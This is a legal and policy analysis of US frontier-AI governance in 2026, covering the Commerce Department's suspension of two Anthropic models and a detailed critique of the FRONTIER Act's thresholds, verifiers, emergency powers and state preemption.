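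In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger. It had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, previously known flaws, and found that other public models could discover them without any trick. It added that no developer can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release.

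Outsiders can't tell who was right about Fable, but the general argument for speed is sound. If a model on sale to hundreds of millions of people could help an enemy break into a power grid, officials would need to act that day and explain later rather than spend a year writing a rule. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because publishing a method for getting around safeguards would help attackers, and publishing a test would let developers train their models to pass it.

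None of this explains why the government has to hide its legal authority or the steps in its review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers at least know whether officials will review their models. Officials had no time to consult anyone on June 12, but they had plenty by August, so urgency doesn't explain their conduct in the months that followed.

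### What Congress and the public learned

Congress got no formal chance to review the ban. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) says the members' understanding of the action came from public accounts and conversations with experts. They asked which laws Lutnick had used, what evidence he had, who could restore access, and whether he would follow the comment procedure if he sought to control other models. The public could read the letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg had obtained and published it.

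Kessler answered some of these questions at the July hearing. He said the ban had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but don't have to sign off on is-informed letters. He said the government had assessed the risk itself, and referred to a testing center elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He expected more rules on releasing frontier models, though he said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department was making major policy through private letters to companies.

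The administration said even less about its testing framework. When it announced in early August that the framework was finished, it would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and the framework's legal basis, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

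The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but the government refused that too, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, it withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government claimed exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal documents. The privilege exemption usually doesn't protect a finished policy that an agency applies to outsiders, but the other two might.

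The June 12 action was faster than every other arrangement for controlling AI models, taking hours to impose and 18 days to remove. But hardly anyone outside the executive branch could affect it. Commerce published no criteria, took no comments and gave Congress no waiting period to object.

### Where the power went

In June 2026, the lack of an AI law left the decision with the Commerce Department, under a statute that Congress had passed eight years earlier for exports in general. The statute has no criteria written for AI models, and the power it grants has no expiry date. Legislators who distrust agencies may therefore be mistaken if they think that refusing to pass an AI law keeps the decision in Congress. Members had bills to consider, including a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for mandatory federal evaluation of advanced models. That bill would at least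 have made members debate who should decide and how.

By not passing a new statute, Congress did limit what officials can do. They can't require every developer to submit its models for testing, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme that lacked a statute. Export law is also an awkward substitute, because a company that could verify its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans throughout the ban, however dangerous the model was. But a developer with a lot to lose may agree to requests that officials could not enforce, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and a court can do little about a request that a company has accepted.

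Congress would have difficulty taking the power back, because the President could veto any law that narrowed the export statute. The Congressional Review Act probably doesn't cover a letter to one company. Members could ask GAO whether the testing framework counts as a rule, as they did with the Interior Department's land plans, but GAO would first have to see it. Congress has more leverage through the budget. Kessler's bureau wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and the committees that decide on the increase could make it conditional on publishing the framework.

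A new AI law would not automatically fix this either. If Congress created a careful emergency power, such as the one proposed in the FRONTIER Act, but left the export law alone, an impatient official could still use the export law because it has fewer conditions. Conner therefore wants disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override to apply to any restriction on a model, whichever law the government uses.

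## The FRONTIER Act: a limited delegation proposed in Congress

Six weeks after the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market, House members introduced a bill to stop officials from doing so in the same way again. Its name, the FRONTIER Act, stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. The bill, H.R. 9925, would create an emergency power that requires written findings and is subject to time limits and court review. It would also let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, write and revise some safety rules for frontier models. Congress would keep most of the power to decide which models the law covers.

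Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the bill's six sponsors, three from each party. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### What Congress would decide itself

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of those below it.

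| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
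| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

The bill's compute threshold and most of its definition of catastrophic risk match California's. Its list of reportable incidents is broader. A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was harmed, which California's law doesn't require.

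Congress would also decide how much risk is acceptable. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, the EPA may not weigh costs against health when it sets a limit. The bill's test gives officials an imprecise goal, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic.

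### Three sets of rules in 180 days

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue three sets of rules, all by notice and comment. One would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Another would govern how private verifiers get and lose their licenses. The third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require new disclosures. The Under Secretary would have to review the framework rules at least once a year, but the bill sets no review schedule for the other two.

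The deadline is less than half the 401 days that Cato found for the median major rule, and the new office would have to hire people first. Large developers must publish their frameworks a year after enactment even if the rules are late, but very large developers don't need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. An office that was slow or opposed to independent verification could therefore postpone it for years.

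The framework rules also have a gap that the sponsors probably didn't intend. Section 4 lists what a framework must contain and sets penalties for violating "this section", but it doesn't oblige developers to meet the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary issues under section 3. The sponsors seem to think it does, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements". A developer that ignored those requirements could argue that it owed no penalty. A judge might well reject that argument, since Congress probably wouldn't order an official to write minimum requirements that nobody had to meet. Adding a phrase to section 4 that makes compliance mandatory would avoid a lawsuit over the question.

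### Verifiers whose methods must keep pace

The bill specifies no tests. For very large developers, it relies on *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that the Under Secretary licenses. An applicant must submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and how it will update them as models change. The Under Secretary can license the applicant only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and must revoke the license if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete.

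A verifier could therefore replace an outdated test without a new rule, as long as it followed its approved plan. Suppose a new model answers every question in the biological-weapons test, so the verifier switches to a harder test and concludes that the developer's safeguards no longer work. The verifier has seven days to report this to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that response is adequate. This takes about three weeks, much less time than any rulemaking.

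However, the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to fix the problem. It penalizes developers for denying a verifier access or failing to respond, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might let the Under Secretary order a fix. But that phrase appears in a list about supervising verifiers, so a developer could argue that it refers only to verifiers' mistakes. If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

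The developer would also choose and hire its own verifier. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules, and GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Verifiers may find it difficult to stay independent with so few possible clients, because losing one might put them out of business. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a different proposal, notes that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent.

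People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade firms to enter a risky new business, but it would also give them less reason to be careful. Their main remaining reason would be the risk of losing their license.

### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary may increase the compute threshold and the financial thresholds by regulation. Each should be set at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase takes effect at least 180 days after the final rule is published.

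If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, and the Under Secretary waited for the first required review, an increase might follow this timetable:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The first review is due, and the Under Secretary decides to raise the threshold | July 1, 2029 |
| The Under Secretary publishes the final rule, after Cato's median of 401 days | August 6, 2030 |
| The new threshold takes effect | February 2, 2031 |

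That is 19 months from the decision to the new threshold. The Under Secretary could start before the review is due, but even with a six-month rulemaking, the process would take about a year. The delay would cost some developers money without making anyone less safe, since the stricter rule would stay in force in the meantime. The 180-day wait is still puzzling, because companies hardly need six months to prepare for fewer duties, though it does give Congress time to object under the Congressional Review Act.

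Suppose the 2029 review finds that the threshold is too high. At the threefold yearly improvement used as an illustration for California, a dangerous ability that took 10^26 operations in July 2027 would take a ninth as many two years later. The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover models that gained the ability with fewer operations. The bill also doesn't require anyone to recommend a reduction to Congress, because the published decision only has to address whether an increase is warranted.

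Only a new statute could lower the threshold. Congress might pass one within a week of a disaster, or might never pass one. Any bill it had not passed by January 3, 2031, when that Congress would end, would have to be reintroduced.

Congress would tell the Under Secretary to cover the dangerous models and take better algorithms into account, which usually means lowering the threshold, but would only let the Under Secretary raise it. The bill also leaves unclear whether the Under Secretary could undo a mistaken increase. Returning from 10^27 to 10^26 would be a reduction, although it would only restore the number that Congress chose. Congress could settle the question by letting the Under Secretary set the threshold "at any level not below 10^26".

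The clause that decides who has to obey the law also needs a technical correction. In the version dated July 22, it refers to lettered subsections of the definitions, but the definitions are numbered. The letters follow the same order as the numbers, with the twelfth letter matching the twelfth definition, so a court could work out what Congress meant.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could reject the advice. An order could apply to everyone or only to certain users, and it would normally cover modified versions of the model.

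Suppose a verifier reports that a new model can plan attacks on power grids and that its safeguards have failed. The Secretary could issue a *provisional order* that day after making a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger could not wait. If the developer used all the time it had to request a hearing, the process would run like this:

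| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Four congressional committees must have a copy and the reasons for it |
| 10 | The developer's last chance to request a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary's deadline for holding the hearing and deciding |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

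At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that the evidence supported it. But the Secretary would decide the outcome. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons, and the Secretary could renew it every 90 days by making a new finding. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. A developer that violated an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

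The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to handle the case as quickly as possible. The court could set aside an order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Courts generally could not review a provisional order unless a final order followed, except to hear claims that the emergency provisions, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violate the Constitution.

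The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and under the bill the Secretary could take 30 days just to decide the hearing. Anthropic would have had a right to see the government's evidence, and Congress would have received the order within three days. But if the Secretary had then dropped the order, Anthropic could not have brought an ordinary court challenge. An official who wanted a model off the market for a month could exploit this, but only once on the same facts. The public might not learn the reasons, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

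The definition of an emergency is also broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of disaster. A risk can therefore be present today even if the disaster might be years away. A judge might give some weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but courts usually follow a statute's own definition. Legislators who want to limit the power to urgent cases should require that the harm itself be likely to happen soon.

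To keep officials from using older laws with fewer conditions, the bill would make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction imposed another way. But officials might give a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign spies, and rely on export law again. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

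Both the emergency power and this protection apply only to models above the compute threshold. If a dangerous model had taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train, it would fall below the threshold and the Secretary could not use the new power. The government would still have to rely on export law, and the developer would have none of the new safeguards. Each increase in the threshold would exclude more models from both.

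### How the clauses would fare in court

Most of the bill's delegations are express, so judges would probably leave the choices to the Under Secretary. For example, the Under Secretary would write the criteria for a "substantial modification", a term judges might otherwise have to interpret.

The Under Secretary's power over safety frameworks is less clear. A framework has to explain how the developer identifies dangerous abilities and decides whether to release a model. If the Under Secretary's "minimum requirements" included passing a particular biological-weapons test, a developer would argue that the Under Secretary could demand a better explanation but could not choose the test. The Under Secretary would reply that the rules must cover the listed topics "at a minimum", so they can also go further. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would choose the best reading. Trahan's office calls the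 rulemaking authority "narrow", which suggests that the sponsors did not mean to let the Under Secretary impose major new duties. If they do want the Under Secretary to be able to require specific tests, they should add that power to the text.

The threshold power easily meets the intelligible principle requirement. An instruction to cover developers who present catastrophic risk and exclude those who don't is at least as definite as an instruction to collect "sufficient" money for telecommunications. The bill gives less explicit guidance for the framework rules, but courts would read that guidance together with the definition of catastrophic risk. The emergency power should also survive the major questions doctrine, because Congress would expressly authorize the Secretary to suspend a model.

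The verifiers would probably pass the test for private delegation because they would resemble the private company that prepares estimates for the FCC. They can investigate, recommend and refer, but only a government official can stop a model. The arrangement would be less likely to pass if the Under Secretary used the bill's unclear phrase about "corrective action" to make the verifiers' recommendations binding automatically. An official could avoid that problem by reviewing each recommendation before enforcing it.

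### Who could change the rules under the other proposals

On June 2, Obernolte and Trahan had published a much broader U.S. House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, in statute. Under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, the center would have written voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that most of the director's responsibilities went to the new Under Secretary in July.

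By September, Senate negotiators were working on their own draft, which would impose a *duty of care* on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care usually means acting as a reasonably careful company would. It can become stricter as safety methods improve without a change to the statute, so it partly avoids the updating problem. But courts often decide what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong, so it is hard for companies to know in advance which tests to run.

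Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency authority over dangerous models. Jacobs said it was "built to adapt as the technology changes", but the announcement did not identify the official who would adapt it. The three differ most from Obernolte and Trahan in that they would let states adopt stronger rules while Congress did nothing. They released a discussion draft of the full text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

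### Whether the office would be strong enough

The Under Secretary would be one of the most important AI regulators in the world, but the Secretary of Commerce could appoint anyone to the job without a Senate vote. The LessWrong post notes that the President appoints all the other Under Secretaries of Commerce with the Senate's consent. The June draft gave similar work to a center director, and the post attributes the difference to this change of title.

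Skipping Senate confirmation would save time, which matters if the first rules are due in 180 days. The arrangement is probably lawful, because the Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint lower-ranking officers. But senators would lose a chance to question the person who could exempt companies by raising the thresholds. They could keep both speed and oversight by letting an acting official start the first rules while they considered a permanent appointee.

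Funding may be a bigger weakness. Large developers would pay fees to cover the cost of their registration, but the bill provides no similar funding for writing rules, licensing verifiers or reviewing incidents. New York, by contrast, charges large developers for the costs of its whole AI office. Under the federal bill, a future Congress could leave all the duties in place but give the office too little money to enforce them.

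### Who should write the safety standards

Large developers would still write their own frameworks, and the yearly audit would only check whether they had followed them, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups urged senators to have the government set binding standards, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

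The sponsors can answer that the bill does constrain companies, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements and licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. Letting companies write the details also lets them adopt a better test at once. This answer is reasonable for the largest developers, but less so for the others. A company that had spent $8 billion on AI in three years would need a framework and an audit, but nobody outside the company would have to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

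Objections to the one-way threshold are harder to answer. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, defends the bill's focus on a "handful of companies". Smaller developers can plan around a threshold that no official can lower. They also need this protection more than large companies do, because an agency could otherwise bring them under the law just as they were trying to grow. But a fixed lower limit, such as 10^25 operations, or advance notice of a reduction could give them much of the same protection. The sponsors have chosen to protect small companies completely from an agency's mistake, which leaves a dangerous small model uncovered until Congress acts.

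### What the states would lose

The bill would preempt, or override, state law in three areas. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Colorado's law on discrimination would probably survive because it deals with other harms. States could also keep their general laws, protect children and regulate how people and companies use AI.

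The June draft was broader but would have preempted state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill has no end date. The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of feedback, according to Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), had called the June draft the best federal proposal so far but harmful overall because of its preemption. After these changes, he called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he noted that it still had flaws.

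Companies have a good argument for a single set of rules, because they would otherwise have to report the same incident to several governments with different forms and deadlines. State attorneys general would still have a role, because they could opt in to receive reports and sue companies under the federal law.

But the preemption clause works badly with the one-way threshold. The federal duties start above 10^26 operations, while the ban on state laws protects the developer of any AI model. Suppose California's Department of Technology concludes in 2029 that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations are dangerous. Neither California nor the Under Secretary could make those models' developers publish safety frameworks until Congress acted. The sponsors could fix this by limiting the ban to models that the federal law covers.

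The word "new" may cause another dispute. California could argue that the duties in SB 53 are not new because companies already have them. A developer would answer that the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, which makes sense only if the ban covers existing laws. The developer has the better argument, but the sponsors could settle the dispute by deleting "new".

The July bill also omits the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, points out that an employee could report an incident through the new confidential channel and then be fired for it. The lack of protection affects updating as well as enforcement, because employees may be the first to notice that a test has stopped working.

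### What Congress could manage without delegating

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). House committees approved 11 that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones.

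These numbers suggest that writing bills is not the main obstacle. Obernolte and Trahan turned a public draft into a revised 74-page bill in seven weeks. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and chaired the House task force on the subject in 2024, so he knows more about it than most members. But the mistakes in the threshold and framework clauses show that even knowledgeable sponsors can easily get technical drafting wrong. If Congress kept all the technical rules in statutes, it would have to do this kind of work every year and then find time for a vote.

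Congress used to have more help with technical questions. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff studied scientific questions for committees under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when it had 143 full-time staff and cost about $22 million a year. The House also cut its committee staff by about a third that year. GAO has taken over some of the office's work and created a science and technology team in 2019, but that team has to cover all technologies, not just AI.

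The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it. Its experts could advise members on whether a threshold had become too high, which the FRONTIER Act would not require the Under Secretary to do. The experts could not set the threshold themselves, because *Bowsher* bars an office under Congress's control from executing the law.

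The House sent the FRONTIER Act to both its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, and LegiScan's record from September 9 lists no later action. Congress could instead create a single permanent committee for AI, similar to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that existed from 1946 to 1977. That committee's members came from both houses, could develop expertise over many years, and could send bills to either floor. An AI committee could hold regular hearings on the thresholds and draft corrections quickly. But its members might grow too close to the companies they oversaw, and existing committees would resist losing their authority.

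Better staff and a new committee would make Congress more likely to notice an outdated threshold and write a sound amendment, but both houses would still have to vote on it. Congress could create a fast track for threshold changes, with limited debate and a guaranteed vote on a number the Under Secretary recommended. The FRONTIER Act contains no such procedure, so a one-line amendment to lower the threshold would have to compete for time with every other bill.
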